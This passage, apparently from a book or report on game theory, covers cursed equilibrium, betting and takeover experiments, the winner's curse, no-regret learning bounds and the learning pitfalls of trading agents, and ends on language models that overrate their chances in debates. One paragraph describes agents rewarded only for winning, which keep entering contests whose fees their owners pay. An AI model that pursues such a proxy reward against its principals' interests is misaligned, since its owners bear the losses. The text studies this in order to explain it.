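In the dice game under mutual consent, a level-0 player's decision to join reveals nothing about its number, so level 1 plays like the naive player. Levels 2 and 3 follow the reasoning that Alice and Bob used against a naive opponent, so level 2 joins only on a 6 and level 3 never joins.

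When a level-1 player meets a level-2 player, they compete in 1 of every 12 rounds. The level-2 player gains an average of 0.617 from each contest, and the level-1 player loses an average of 0.717. The level-2 player reasons more deeply and has judged the contest correctly, so only the level-1 player is mistaken.

A level-1 player and a fully cursed player behave identically in this game but make different mistakes. The level-1 player has a wrong idea of how the opponent plays but draws the right conclusions from it, while the cursed player may know exactly how the opponent plays and still misjudge what that means for her own payoff.

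### Cursed players who cannot predict each other

Cursed equilibrium assumes that players know how often their opponents take each action, yet still make such a basic mistake. Players usually need experience to learn these frequencies, but experience should also show them that they are losing money. In *Cursed Rationalizability*, Cohen and Li (2026) drop the assumption that players know the frequencies but keep the mistake.

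The method starts with every action open to every type. It deletes any action that a cursed player would not choose under any belief about how the others might play. It then repeats the deletion, allowing only beliefs in which the others play their remaining actions. The actions that survive every round are *cursed-rationalizable*. Game theorists already used the same procedure, called rationalizability, for players who make full inferences.

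One of Cohen and Li's examples shows how far apart the two can be. A market is good with probability 3/4 and bad with probability 1/4. The first player knows whether the market is good. She gains 1 by participating in a good market and loses 1 by participating in a bad one, so she participates only when it is good. The second player doesn't know whether it is good. He gets 0 if he stays out and the payoffs in this table if he enters.

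| | Good market | Bad market |
|---|---|---|
| First player participates | +1 | +1 |
| First player stays out | −1 | −5 |

A player who makes the full inference realises that he will be alone only in a bad market. Entering is worth 3/4 × 1 + 1/4 × (−5) = −0.5, so he stays out.

A fully cursed player also knows that the first player will participate three quarters of the time, but he forgets that being alone would mean the market was bad. He averages over both kinds of market and puts the loss from being alone at 3/4 × 1 + 1/4 × 5 = 2. Entering then seems to be worth 3/4 × 1 + 1/4 × (−2) = +0.25, so his only best action is to enter, whereas the only best action for a player who remembers what being alone implies is to stay out.

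More steps of thought would not help the cursed player here, because he already works out when the first player participates and still enters. A level-1 player enters only if he starts by assuming that the first player participates at least two thirds of the time, whatever the state. Players at level 2 and above stay out, because they work out when the first player participates and draw the right conclusion.

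In the dice game, a fully cursed player doesn't need to know how often the opponent joins. As long as Alice thinks there is some chance that Bob will join on any number, a contest seems profitable to her if she has a 4, 5 or 6 and unprofitable otherwise. The naive outcome can therefore arise without experience or agreement between the players' expectations.

Dropping the assumption that players predict each other correctly can also create new bets. In another of Cohen and Li's examples, two players can each take a sure payment of 1 or gamble on a coin that only one of them has seen. In cursed equilibrium, both always take the payment, whatever the value of χ. But if χ is at least 1/2, gambling is also cursed-rationalizable. Each of the guesses that justify gambling is reasonable on its own, but they cannot all be right.

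### Betting games in the laboratory

Doron Sonsino, Ido Erev and Sharon Gilat designed a betting game in 2002 that comes close to the theory of speculative trade. Ylva Søvik used it for the experiments in *Strength of dominance and depths of reasoning* (2009). The game has four equally likely states. The bet takes place only if both players accept; otherwise, each receives 1.

| State | Player 1's payoff from the bet | Player 2's payoff from the bet | Player 1 learns | Player 2 learns |
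|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +32 | −32 | "A or B" | "A" |
| B | −28 | +28 | "A or B" | "B or C" |
| C | +20 | −20 | "C or D" | "B or C" |
| D | −16 | +16 | "C or D" | "D" |

The payoffs from the bet add up to zero, while refusing gives the players a total of 2, so every bet leaves them 2 worse off in total. Yet everyone except a Player 2 who sees "A" expects to do better by betting. Player 1 expects to win 2 on average after either message, and Player 2 expects to win 4 on average after "B or C".

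Careful players would refuse the bet. Player 2 rejects it in state A, so a Player 1 who sees "A or B" can bet only in state B, where he loses 28, and he should refuse too. A Player 2 who sees "B or C" can then bet only in state C, where she loses 20, so she refuses. A Player 1 who sees "C or D" can then bet only in state D, where he also loses, so he should refuse as well.

Cohen and Li report that a substantial share of Søvik's subjects still accepted the bet after each of the three messages that leave two states open. After "A or B", where refusing takes the least thought, the acceptance rate halved in later rounds.

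Cohen and Li calculate how cursed a player must be, measured by χ, before betting is the only sensible choice. A Player 1 who sees "A or B" gives up 29 by betting against someone who accepts only in state B, since he loses 28 instead of receiving 1. If he ignores what acceptance reveals, he thinks he gains 1, because he compares an average of 2 from betting with the payment of 1. The imagined gain outweighs the real loss only if χ is at least 29/30. The threshold is 7/8 for "B or C" and "C or D". People bet more often on messages with lower thresholds.

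Some of these bets may not be mistakes. A player who expects the other to refuse loses nothing by saying yes, because both will receive 1 either way. Søvik therefore ran a second version in which a player who offers to bet and is refused gets 0 instead of 1. Betting on the three uncertain messages fell by 20 to 27 percentage points. Cohen and Li think a mixture of people with different values of χ could explain the drop, since only highly cursed players have a reason to bet in the second version.

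Limited steps of reasoning do not explain all such betting either. *On loss aversion, level-1 reasoning, and betting* (Erev, Gilat-Yihyie and colleagues, 2015) studied bets that lose money for the players as a group. People often accepted these bets even when a level-1 player would have refused and loss aversion, the tendency to weigh losses more heavily than gains, should have made them more cautious.

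### When either side can force a fight

Cursedness has the opposite effect under the either-side rule. If Bob holds back only on a 1, Alice's choice matters only when he has a 1, so with a 2 she is sure to win any contest her choice causes. Choosing the contest is then worth +0.95, but the naive value of a 2 is −0.55, so she holds back when χ is above 0.63. Fully rational players compete in 35 of every 36 rounds. When χ is between 0.45 and 0.81, there is an equilibrium with contests in 32 of 36 rounds, and when χ is 0.74 or above, there is one with contests in 27 of 36.

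*The Compromise Game* (Carrillo and Palfrey, 2008) tested people under this rule. Each player privately received a strength, drawn at random between 0 and 1, and chose to fight or retreat. If either fought, the stronger player got 1 and the weaker got 0. If both retreated, each got a compromise payment of 0.50 in some sessions and 0.39 in others.

Rational players always end up fighting, by the same reasoning that led Alice and Bob to choose the contest on lower and lower numbers.

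Subjects chose to fight only 50 to 70 percent of the time, and in some sessions both players retreated in almost a quarter of matches. A fully cursed player would fight whenever her strength exceeded the compromise payment, which would happen 50 percent of the time when the payment was 0.50 and 61 percent when it was 0.39. Most subjects used a cutoff of this kind, though it varied a good deal from person to person.

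A preference for fairness doesn't seem to explain the retreats well. Two players who always fight get an average of 0.50 each, compared with 0.39 each if they compromise, so fighting is just as fair on average and more profitable. Because fighting did not lower the players' combined payoff, the experiment measures a failure of inference but not joint loss.

In half of the treatments, one player moved first, and the other chose only after seeing that the first had retreated. Second movers fought more often and made better use of their strength. Cursed equilibrium predicts the same behavior in both roles, so it cannot explain this difference. Carrillo and Palfrey got the best fit by combining cursedness with random errors that become less likely the more they reduce a player's payoff. They found almost no learning among the players.

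### Buying a company from someone who knows its value

In the *takeover game*, which William Samuelson and Max Bazerman introduced in 1985, a company's owner has private information about its value and the buyer has none. The company is worth between 0 and 100 to the owner, with every value equally likely, and 50% more to the buyer. The buyer makes a single offer, which the owner accepts if it exceeds the company's value to them.

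Suppose the buyer offers 60. The owner sells only if the company is worth less than 60, so the companies sold are worth an average of 30 to their owners and 45 to the buyer. The buyer loses 15 on an average purchase. At any offer up to 100, she loses an average of a quarter of the price, so her best offer is zero. A fully cursed buyer expects any company she buys to be worth 75 to her and offers 37.5.

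Most of Samuelson and Bazerman's subjects offered between 50 and 75. In a later experiment, Sheryl Ball, Bazerman and John Carroll let people play 20 times and told them their profit after each round. On the same scale, the average offer fell only from 57 to 55. One reason may be that losses are hard to see at first, because a buyer who offers 60 still makes money on a third of her purchases.

These offers are higher than even a fully cursed buyer would make, so people might simply like making high offers. Charles Holt and Roger Sherman tested this in 1994 by varying the range of possible values. The seller was a computer, and subjects knew the rule it followed.

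| Value to the owner | Rational offer | Fully cursed offer | Average offer made |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.50 to 6.00 | 3.00 | 3.56 | 3.78 |
| 1.00 to 3.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.03 |
| 0.50 to 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.74 |

In the last row, people offered too little. A higher offer attracts better companies, and when the range is narrow the better quality is worth the higher price. A buyer who overlooks this effect on quality offers too little, and the same mistake makes her offer too much in the first row. A general taste for high offers would not produce both errors. But in both rows people went beyond the fully cursed offer, so something else also affected them.

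### The winner's curse

In the auctions that researchers use to study the winner's curse, the object is worth the same to every bidder, but bidders' estimates of its value differ. A bidder who forgets that the highest estimate usually wins tends to overpay.

Bazerman and Samuelson demonstrated the effect in 1983 by auctioning jars of coins to students. Each jar contained $8.00. The students' guesses averaged $5.13, but the winning bids averaged $10.01.

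John Kagel and Dan Levin ran a more controlled version in 1986. In some of their auctions, each bidder received an estimate that could be off by up to 12 in either direction. Except near the ends of the range of possible values, a rational bidder should bid about 12 less than her estimate. Under Eyster and Rabin's formula, a fully cursed bidder subtracts only 6 when there are four bidders and 3.4 when there are seven. She therefore bids more aggressively when she has more rivals, even though the winning estimate is then more likely to be too high.

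Eyster and Rabin worked out which value of χ best fitted the bids.

| Bidders | Auctions | Winner's average profit | Best-fitting χ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 132 | +2.75 | 0.42 |
| 5 | 100 | +2.39 | 0.38 |
| 6 | 12 | −3.46 | 0.68 |
| 7 | 131 | −1.41 | 0.43 |

χ hardly changes if we exclude the six-bidder row, which is based on only 12 auctions. The same degree of error produced a profit with four bidders and a loss with seven, so the figures can be explained without assuming that people think differently in large auctions, as researchers had suggested. The model does much worse with three bidders, who bid more than even fully cursed players would.

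Overconfidence is easier to rule out in auctions where each bidder knows part of the value. In Christopher Avery and Kagel's 1997 experiment, two bidders each received a number between 1 and 4, and the object was worth the sum of the two. Neither bidder could be overconfident about her own number, because she knew exactly how much it added to the object's value.

The higher bidder won and paid the lower bid. In equilibrium, rational bidders bid twice their own number. Fully cursed bidders add 2.5, the average of the other number, to their own. They therefore bid too much on low numbers and too little on high ones, and subjects' bids followed this pattern. Eyster and Rabin concede that a preference for bids near the middle of the scale would produce the same pattern. They answer that in most other auction experiments, people bid too much on high and low estimates alike, which such a preference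 cannot explain.

Across all the experiments they analysed, Eyster and Rabin found that any χ between 0 and 0.6 fitted better than full rationality, with one exception, which came from an experiment on jury voting. A juror's vote matters only if the other votes are close to the required number, so she should consider what those votes imply about the defendant's guilt. In small juries, the results gave no direct support for cursedness.

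### Is the mistake about other people?

People make a mistake similar to cursedness even when they have no opponent to misunderstand. In 2009, Charness and Levin replaced the owner in the takeover game with cards that the buyer turned over, and people still bid too much. When the researchers simplified the task and presented it as a direct choice between lotteries, most of the overbidding disappeared.

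The lotteries left the subjects with less reasoning to do. In the original task, a buyer has to imagine that her offer has been accepted and work out what would then be true. Psychologists and economists call this *contingent thinking*. Its difficulty could also explain why second movers did better in the compromise game, since they had already seen the other player retreat and did not have to imagine it.

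Lea Nagel, Muriel Niederle and Emanuel Vespa (2025) had participants bid against computer players that copied the participants' own past bids. Cohen and Li take the results as evidence against the idea that cursed players hold false beliefs about how their opponents behave. They prefer to say that cursed players understand their opponents but forget to connect what the opponents know with their own payoffs.

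Other evidence suggests that many people do connect other players' choices to what those players know. In *Adverse and Advantageous Selection in the Laboratory*, Ali, Mihm and colleagues (2021) studied games in which only one of two players had private information. The informed player's choice was bad news for the uninformed player in some games and good news in others. They compared these games with versions in which neither player had private information, so neither could learn anything from the other's choice.

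People behaved very differently in the two settings, so they did not ignore selection entirely. More of them accounted for selection when they did not have to guess how the other player would behave. They also responded more strongly to bad news than to good, which Ali and colleagues connect to what people can learn from the payoffs they see. A single value of χ for everyone would miss both this asymmetry and the variation between people.

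### A beginner's mistake?

The economist Drew Fudenberg objected in 2006 that cursedness usually declines with experience. He concluded that "the curse, while real, is not an equilibrium phenomenon". Cursed equilibrium requires players to predict each other's behaviour, and players with enough practice to do that may also have had enough to stop making the mistake.

Avery and Kagel's auctions support part of this objection. The best-fitting χ was 1.48 for people who had played only seven practice auctions, which is above the theory's limit because some of them bid more than the object could be worth. It was 0.63 for people who had played 25 auctions. Experience removed more than half of the error, but the experienced bidders were still closer to fully cursed than to rational.

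Practice helped less in other games. Offers in the takeover game barely changed over 20 rounds, and players in the compromise game learned almost nothing. Cohen and Li note that the winner's curse in auctions persists despite high stakes and moderate experience, and fades only among people with a great deal of practice. That practice may not carry over to a new setting. Managers of construction firms, who bid for contracts for a living, did no better than students in a 1989 experiment by Douglas Dyer, Kagel and Levin.

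Eyster and Rabin offer one reason the error could last. New bidders may see what people bid in earlier auctions but not what those people knew or what the objects turned out to be worth. They would then learn how often to expect each bid, but not how bids relate to value. This describes a fully cursed equilibrium, although Eyster and Rabin doubt that a similar story could justify values of χ between 0 and 1.

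Cohen and Li accept the tension and separate the mistake from the assumption of equilibrium. They argue that the mistake matters most in dealings that people rarely repeat, such as the takeover of a company or a litigant's choice between settling and going to trial. People in these dealings have not learned to predict the other side, and cursed rationalizability does not require that they have. It explains how beginners behave without implying that they will never learn.

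Large, experienced firms may overbid too. Kenneth Hendricks, Robert Porter and Bryan Boudreau compared companies' bids for American oil and gas leases with what the tracts later produced. Thirteen of the 18 firms they examined would have earned more if they had cut all their bids by a constant proportion. The firms made money overall but lost money in auctions with seven or more bidders and roughly equal information.

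## What repeated learning does to mutual optimism

Suppose Alice and Bob play the dice game thousands of times under the mutual-consent rule, and neither thinks about the other. Both begin by joining on a 4, 5 or 6. Each records the results of joining on each number and stops joining on a number once those results show a clear loss.

The players' records already reflect who agrees to play. When Alice joins with a 4, she gets 0 if Bob declines, and he declines with exactly the numbers a 4 can beat. Her record for 4s therefore contains ties and losses but no wins. The table gives the average payoff from joining with each number, including the rounds in which the other player declines.

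| The other player joins on | Joining with a 4 | Joining with a 5 | Joining with a 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 5 or 6 | −0.358 | −0.025 | +0.308 |
| 5 or 6 | −0.350 | −0.183 | +0.150 |
| 6 | −0.175 | −0.175 | −0.008 |

The learners give up 4s first. After about eight 4s, or 50 rounds, the average payoff from a 4 will typically be two standard errors below zero, a common test for ruling out bad luck. A 5 loses so little at this stage that the same test would take about 2,100 of them, or 13,000 rounds. But once the other player has given up 4s, a 5 loses much more, and about 110 further rounds are enough. The learners therefore give up the numbers in the same order as in Fey and Ramsay's argument.

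Players take longest to stop joining on a 6, because doing so was profitable while the other player still joined on lower numbers. If Alice has made 5 points with her 6s by the time Bob joins only on a 6, she will lose those points after 100 ties at 0.05 each, which takes about 3,600 rounds. She would stop sooner if she gave recent results more weight.

Many learning agents also try random actions occasionally to check whether anything has changed, which can keep the contests going. Suppose Bob joins on every 6 and, at random, on more than 1 in 95 of the hands he would otherwise decline. Alice's 6s then win often enough to make up for the ties. She should therefore keep joining on 6s, and the contests continue unless the random joining stops.

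### A limit on the number of contests

*Regret* is how much more a learner would have earned by playing the best single strategy throughout. A *no-regret* learner is one whose regret per round shrinks towards zero as play continues. If both players are no-regret learners, they can have only a limited number of contests, whatever learning method each uses. This derivation uses only the definition of regret and the rules of the game, not a published theorem.

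1. Under the mutual-consent rule, a player who always declined would earn exactly 0. The best fixed strategy earns at least that much, so a learner with regret R must have a total payoff of at least −R.
2. Let R₁ and R₂ be the two players' regrets. Their combined payoff is then at least −(R₁ + R₂).
3. Each contest reduces their combined payoff by 2c, so after N contests it is −2cN.
4. So 2cN is at most R₁ + R₂, and N is at most (R₁ + R₂)/(2c).

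Suppose each player's regret after T rounds is √T, and c is 0.05.

| Rounds | Most contests possible | Share of rounds | Greatest joint loss per 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 632 | 63% | 6.3 |
| 10,000 | 2,000 | 20% | 2.0 |
| 1,000,000 | 20,000 | 2% | 0.2 |
| 100,000,000 | 200,000 | 0.2% | 0.02 |

Two naive players compete in 25 percent of rounds, so the bound does not rule out naive play until after round 6,400. But naive players are not no-regret learners. Against a naive opponent, the best fixed strategy is to join only on a 6, and a player who also joins on 4s and 5s scores about 0.064 points less per round. Over 10,000 rounds, that adds up to a regret of about 640, more than the 100 that the table allows.

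Regret that grows with √T is realistic. *Bayes correlated equilibria and no-regret dynamics* (Fujii, 2023) gives an algorithm for games with private information that achieves this rate under a stricter definition of regret, and proves that no algorithm can improve on it by more than a constant factor. The constant matters in practice, because a regret of 3√T would triple every figure in the table and make the bound uninformative for the first 1,000 rounds.

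A lower fee allows more contests because the players learn less from each one. But the joint loss, 2cN, cannot exceed R₁ + R₂, whatever the fee.

The bound requires neither a common prior nor common knowledge. It holds even if the dice are loaded and the players have absurd theories about each other, as long as their regret stays low. The bound also covers the tennis bet, in which Alice and Bob disagreed about the odds from the start. If they bet on every match between the same two tennis players, they lose a combined 0.10 each time, so at least one of them must eventually have a losing record. A no-regret learner would respond by refusing the bet, but in a single match neither has a record to learn from.

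#### Where the bound fails

Both players have to learn, because a player's low regret limits only that player's own losses. If Alice learns and Bob stays naive, she ends up joining only on a 6, and he keeps losing to her for as long as they play.

The reward also has to match the real payoffs. Suppose the agents' owners pay the fees, but the agents' reward depends only on who wins the point. A tie then gives each agent zero reward, so two agents can keep joining with 6s without regret while their owners pay 0.10 for every contest. A reward that counted wins but not losses would be worse, because joining would never earn an agent less reward than declining.

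Under the either-side rule, holding back is no longer a safe option. If Bob always chooses the contest, Alice gets the same result whatever she does, so she has no regret. In the equilibrium with contests in 35 of every 36 rounds, both players have zero expected regret. Good learning is therefore compatible with almost constant harm in this game, although it prevents harm in the other game, which has the same dice and fee.

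### Which equilibrium learners approach

No-regret learning guarantees something weaker than a Nash equilibrium, in which each player's strategy is a best response to the others', although people often assume that agents who learn well will reach one. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) illustrates this with a form of rock-paper-scissors. Its payoffs fit a game in which a win is worth 1, a loss is worth −1 and a tie is worth −6 to each player.

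In the only Nash equilibrium, both players choose at random, so they tie a third of the time and lose an average of 2 each. If they instead alternate between scissors against paper and paper against scissors, each wins half the time and averages 0. A player who switched permanently to rock would also average 0, while switching to paper or scissors would lose 3.5 or 2.5 on average, respectively. So neither player regrets the alternation, although it is not a Nash equilibrium.

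This pattern is a *coarse correlated equilibrium*. It is as if a mediator chose a pair of actions and privately told each player which to take, and no player could do better by deciding in advance to ignore the mediator and always take the same action. In a *correlated equilibrium*, each player must also be willing to follow the advice after hearing it. The alternation is not a correlated equilibrium, because a player told to play paper knows that the other will play scissors and would rather play rock.

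The guarantee is about how often each outcome occurs over the whole record of play. Learners may keep changing their actions from round to round even as these frequencies settle.

*No-Regret Learning in Bayesian Games* (Hartline, Syrgkanis and Tardos, 2015) extends the result to players with private information. It treats each type as a separate learner, so Alice with a 4 and Alice with a 5 learn independently, as when she keeps a separate record for each number. If every type is a no-regret learner, play approaches a coarse correlated equilibrium of the game with private information. Each learner only needs to observe its own payoff and doesn't need to know how likely the other players' types are.

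Hartline and colleagues also show that such learners do reasonably well as a group in many auctions. In a sealed-bid auction where the highest bidder pays their bid, for example, the total benefit is at least 63 percent of the best possible. But the theorem assumes that each bidder's value is independent of what the others know, so it doesn't directly cover the dice game, where the value of Alice's 5 depends on Bob's number.

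Fujii allows payoffs to depend on everyone's private information and shows that different kinds of regret lead to different equilibria. One kind compares what a learner earned with what it would have earned by replacing one action with another, separately for each type. Another also considers what the learner would have earned by acting as if it had a different type, for instance by playing its 4s the way it played its 5s. If every player keeps this second kind of regret low, play approaches a *communication equilibrium*, in which players privately report their types to a mediator, the mediator advises each of them what to do, and nobody gains by lying or by ignoring the advice.

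These distinctions make no difference in the dice game under mutual consent. A player can always ignore the advice and decline, so the earlier proof that no contest takes place in equilibrium covers all of these equilibria. The bound on N comes from applying the same reasoning to learners who have not yet reached an equilibrium.

### Can different priors survive experience?

Dekel, Fudenberg and Levine (2002), in *Learning to Play Bayesian Games*, ask whether players who begin with different priors will still disagree after playing many times. Their analysis uses *self-confirming equilibrium*, in which each player acts optimally given their beliefs and observes nothing that contradicts them. The beliefs may still be wrong about things the player never observes.

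One example resembles a bad bet. Two players can each keep a sure 0.75 or gamble on whether a third player chooses left or right. The third player chooses each half the time. The first player's gamble yields 1 if the choice is left and nothing if it is right, and the second player's yields the reverse. The first believes left has a 90 percent chance and the second believes right does, so each expects 0.90 from gambling. If both gamble, they always receive a total of 1, instead of the 1.50 they could have kept.

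If the gamblers can see the third player's choices, this cannot last, because both eventually learn that left and right are equally common and keep the 0.75.

Dekel and colleagues prove more generally that play must match a Nash equilibrium with a correct, and therefore common, prior in two cases. In the first, players observe their own payoffs, and every combination of actions and types produces a different payoff. In the second, players observe each other's actions, and no player's payoff depends on another player's private information. Players who observe nothing can keep any beliefs.

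The dice game meets neither condition exactly. Alice's payoff depends on Bob's number but doesn't reveal it, since her 6 earns 0.95 against either a 4 or a 5. The bound on contests still holds, because she only has to learn whether she does better by joining, even if she is wrong about why.

Dekel and colleagues object to models in which players have learned each other's strategies perfectly yet still disagree about the underlying odds. The experience that teaches players about strategies will usually teach them about the odds too. They do not conclude that economists should always assume a common prior.

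The example from Acemoglu and colleagues, in which two observers disagree forever about the state of a machine, is consistent with this. The observers saw endless readings but never learned the true state. If they had bet on the state of a new machine each day and settled every evening, their results would have shown who was losing. Learning about a bet depends more on how often it is settled than on how much related evidence there is.

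#### Mistakes that produce no evidence

In another example, wrong beliefs last forever. Two players are in one of two possible situations, and each is certain of a different one. Given these beliefs, the row player chooses "up" and the column player chooses "right". That combination gives each a payoff of 0 in either situation, so neither ever sees anything surprising. If both knew the true situation, they could get 1 each.

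An agent can also fail to learn because its type never changes. Suppose a player can stay out, for a payoff of 0, or enter against an opponent who always plays left. Entering against left gives a brave player 1 and a timid player 2. Entering against right would give a brave player 2 and a timid player −1. A player who is brave on some days and timid on others enters on the brave days, learns that the opponent plays left, and then enters on the timid days too. But a player who is always timid and expects right will stay out forever and never discover the mistake.

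In *Multi-agent Bayesian Learning with Best Response Dynamics*, Wu, Amin and Ozdaglar (2021) find the same limitation when players learn about an unknown feature of a game from a shared source, such as a navigation app that reports traffic. Beliefs and strategies both settle down in games where play would settle down if beliefs were fixed. Players then correctly predict the payoffs of the strategies in use, but they may be wrong about strategies that nobody uses.

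These failures are more likely to cause missed opportunities than harmful contests. A player who joins too often can learn from the losses, but one who declines too often receives a payoff of zero every time. If a sponsor replaces the fee with a payment to both players after Alice and Bob have learned never to join, they may never find out. Repeated learning under the mutual-consent rule therefore tends to correct mutual optimism but not excessive caution.

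### Learning from the wrong rolls

An agent that joins whenever a model predicts a good enough chance of winning does not directly learn the value of joining. If a developer trains the model on random pairs of dice, including pairs on which no player would have competed, the agent stays naive no matter how much data the model receives.

An ordinary accuracy test would not reveal the problem. Over all rolls, the model's predictions are calibrated. But in contests between two agents that use it, the model gives each agent an average chance of winning of 2/3, and each wins only 1/3 of the time. (Another third are ties.)

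Training on contests that actually took place corrects this. After one round, the agents join only on a 6, and after another they stop joining. But then there are no new contests to learn from, and a developer who trains the agents on random rolls instead will make them naive again.

If a share m of the examples for each number comes from random rolls and the rest from actual contests, the model assigns a contest the same value as a cursed player with χ = m. With the fee at 0.05, two such agents stop competing on 6s only if random rolls make up less than 6 percent of the examples.

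*Calibrated Stackelberg Games* (Haghtalab, Podimata and Yang, 2023) develops a form of calibration that suits this problem better. It studies an agent that forecasts another player's strategy and chooses the best response to that forecast. For each action, the forecasts only have to be right on average across the rounds in which they lead the agent to choose it.

In the dice game, this means checking the predicted payoff over the rounds in which an agent joins. An agent joins only when it predicts a gain, so if its predictions are right on average over those rounds, it cannot lose overall. But if two agents compete, they cannot both avoid a loss, because each contest lowers their combined payoff by 0.1. Calibration over the rounds an agent joins therefore rules out harmful contests, while calibration over all rolls does not.

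#### When the model itself is wrong

More of the right data may not help a learner who considers only incorrect explanations of it. *Berk-Nash Equilibrium* (Esponda and Pouzo, 2014) gives the example of an instructor who criticises below-average performances and praises above-average ones. Each performance is independent of the last and of anything the instructor says. If performances follow a standard normal distribution, students improve by an average of 0.8 after criticism and get worse by an average of 0.8 after praise, because unusual performances tend to be followed by more ordinary ones. The instructor does not consider this possibility and concludes that criticism works and praise does harm, which every new class appears to confirm.

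In a *Berk-Nash equilibrium*, each player considers a set of explanations and acts optimally given the one that best fits the data. The data depend on how everyone acts. Esponda and Pouzo measure fit by the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is larger the worse an explanation predicts what happens. They prove that if such learners' behaviour settles down, it settles at a Berk-Nash equilibrium. Fully cursed equilibrium is a special case, as is Nash equilibrium when players consider the true explanation and the data can single it out.

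Learning also depends on what the learner observes when nothing happens. *Supplement to "Berk–Nash Equilibrium"* (Esponda and Pouzo, 2016) gives a trading example that treats "no trade" as an observation of its own, separate from the prices and values that a trader can see. A buyer who learns values only from completed trades has a biased sample and may not realise it.

*Adverse selection* is the tendency of sellers with the worst goods to be the most willing to sell. Esponda (2008), in *Behavioral Equilibrium in Economies with Adverse Selection*, studies naive players who ignore what others' actions reveal, but whose beliefs about values and strategies must be consistent with each other. He finds that their mistake makes adverse selection worse, whereas earlier work had suggested the opposite.

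A variation on the takeover game shows how this can happen. A company is worth between 0 and 100 to its owner, with every value equally likely, and 30 more than that to the buyer. The owner accepts any offer above what the company is worth to them, so every sale creates a gain of 30.

| Buyer | What she thinks a company she buys is worth to her | Offer | Chance of a sale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational | 30 plus half her offer | 30 | 30% |
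| Naive, with data on all companies | 80 | 40 | 40% |
| Naive, with data only on her own purchases | 40 | 20 | 20% |

The buyer in the last row may start by offering 40. The companies she gets are worth 50 to her on average, instead of the 80 she expected, so she lowers her offer to 25. This attracts even worse companies, and she lowers it again. She stops at 20, where the companies she buys are worth the 40 she expects. She never realises that a higher offer would bring her better companies.

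Data from real transactions therefore corrected the dice players but made this buyer too cautious. Alice's choice to join doesn't affect which numbers Bob joins on, so her past contests are a fair guide to the next one as long as he keeps the same strategy. But the buyer's offer changes which owners will sell. She would find the right price if she kept a separate record for each offer, as Alice does for each number, but not if she combined all her purchases into one average.

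### Meeting a different partner

An agent that has learned the right lesson from real contests may still have learned it against an unusual partner. Suppose a developer trains an agent against a partner that accepts every contest. The agent learns to join on a 4, 5 or 6, which is the best strategy against this partner and earns 22.5 points per hundred rounds.

Another developer trains a second agent in the same way, and the two agents meet. They play like any two naive players, and each loses an average of 1.25 points per hundred rounds. Neither developer made an error, and neither agent had any regret in training. But regret compares an agent's strategy with the alternatives against the partner it faced, so low regret in training is weak evidence of how the agent will do against a different partner.

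If the agents keep learning, they can recover, though perhaps slowly. Suppose each agent decides by averaging its results from every 4 it has played, including those in training. A 4 earned 0.117 in training and now loses 0.358. The average falls below zero after about a third as many rounds with the new partner as the agent had in training, so an agent trained for 60,000 rounds needs about 20,000 more. If the developers stop all learning before release, the agents will never recover.

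An agent can learn even worse behavior from a partner that always declines. Joining and declining both earn the agent 0 whatever its number, so it has no reason to prefer either and may end up joining every time. If two such agents meet, they compete in every round and together lose 10 points per hundred, four times as much as two naive players.

Under the mutual-consent rule, agents that have learned together never to join get 0 with any partner. This keeps them safe from losses, but they also miss the chance to gain by playing a 6 against a naive partner.

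### Does limited computation reverse the no-trade theorem?

Li and Deng (2025), in *Will AI Trade?*, argue that AI agents may trade even without private information or different beliefs, because their computing power is limited. They conclude that agents with slightly different computing power reach a stable outcome without trade, whereas agents with exactly equal power may not. They say this reverses the usual view that differences between people cause trade.

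In Li and Deng's model, each agent chooses a sequence of actions at the start and repeats it forever. A more powerful agent has a longer sequence. They let both lengths grow without limit while the difference between them becomes negligible relative to the lengths themselves. They prove that the agents can then approach a Nash equilibrium in every finite two-player game if and only if the two lengths always differ from some point on.

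Matching pennies shows why equal sequence lengths can rule out an equilibrium. Two players each choose heads or tails. The first wins if the choices match, and the second wins if they differ. If their sequences have the same length, the first player can win every time by copying the second's sequence, and the second can win every time by playing the opposite of the first's. Whatever the two sequences are, at least one player would gain by changing, so there is no equilibrium.

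Now suppose one sequence has 100 actions and the other has 101. Over 10,100 rounds, every position in one sequence meets every position in the other exactly once. Neither player can line up a sequence with the other's, so their average payoffs depend only on how often each plays heads. If both play it about half the time, neither can gain much by changing, and the possible gain shrinks as the sequences get longer.

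This result is about predictability, and it could matter for copies of the same program that try to act randomly against each other. Li and Deng also show that matching pennies has no equilibrium if agents can choose to use less than their full power.

To connect this result to trade, Li and Deng define reaching a Nash equilibrium as "no trade" and failing to reach one as trade, on the grounds that agents outside equilibrium keep adjusting their strategies. But a buyer who values a car at $3,000 and a seller who values it at $2,000 can trade in equilibrium, and two players of matching pennies who never settle on a strategy have not exchanged anything they both agreed to exchange. Milgrom and Stokey proved that certain agents will not make purely speculative trades, not that every equilibrium is free of trade or that agents outside equilibrium must be trading.

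Li and Deng point out that one can rewrite a game with private information as a larger game in which each player chooses a complete plan. In the dice game, one such plan is "join on a 6, otherwise decline". Both players choosing "never join" in every round is an equilibrium of the larger game whatever the lengths of their sequences, even if they are equal, because neither player needs to be unpredictable. Equal computing power therefore gives Alice and Bob no reason to start competing.

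The model also leaves out learning. Its agents never respond to earlier rounds, so the continual adjustment that Li and Deng identify with trade is their interpretation of the model, not the agents' behavior. They defend the fixed sequences by comparing them to a language model in use, which produces output without changing its parameters. Unlike an agent committed to a fixed sequence, though, such a model can respond to earlier rounds that appear in its prompt.

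## What language models do in contests, auctions and bargaining

A language model could overrate its chances and enter a contest that it should refuse. It could also judge its chances well but ignore what the other side's willingness to compete reveals. Debates between models give direct evidence on the first error. Evidence on the second is less direct and comes mostly from auctions.

### Debates in which both sides expect to win

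Prasad and Nguyen (2025), in *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, ran 60 debates among ten language models on six policy motions. In each debate, two models argued the sides they were assigned. Each wrote an opening speech without seeing the other's, then a rebuttal and a final speech. After each speech, each model privately stated its chance of winning, from 0 to 100, as if betting that many dollars.

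Only one side can win a debate, so the debaters' estimates of their own chances should average 50 percent. The models' estimates averaged 72.9 percent after the opening speeches, 77.7 percent after the rebuttals and 83.3 percent after the final speeches. In 61.7 percent of the debates, both sides put their own chances at 75 percent or more.

In a single debate, two debaters who know different things can both have good reason to be 75 percent confident, so Prasad and Nguyen go too far in calling this mathematically impossible. But a short calculation (not in their paper) shows that calibrated debaters could not both be this confident so often.

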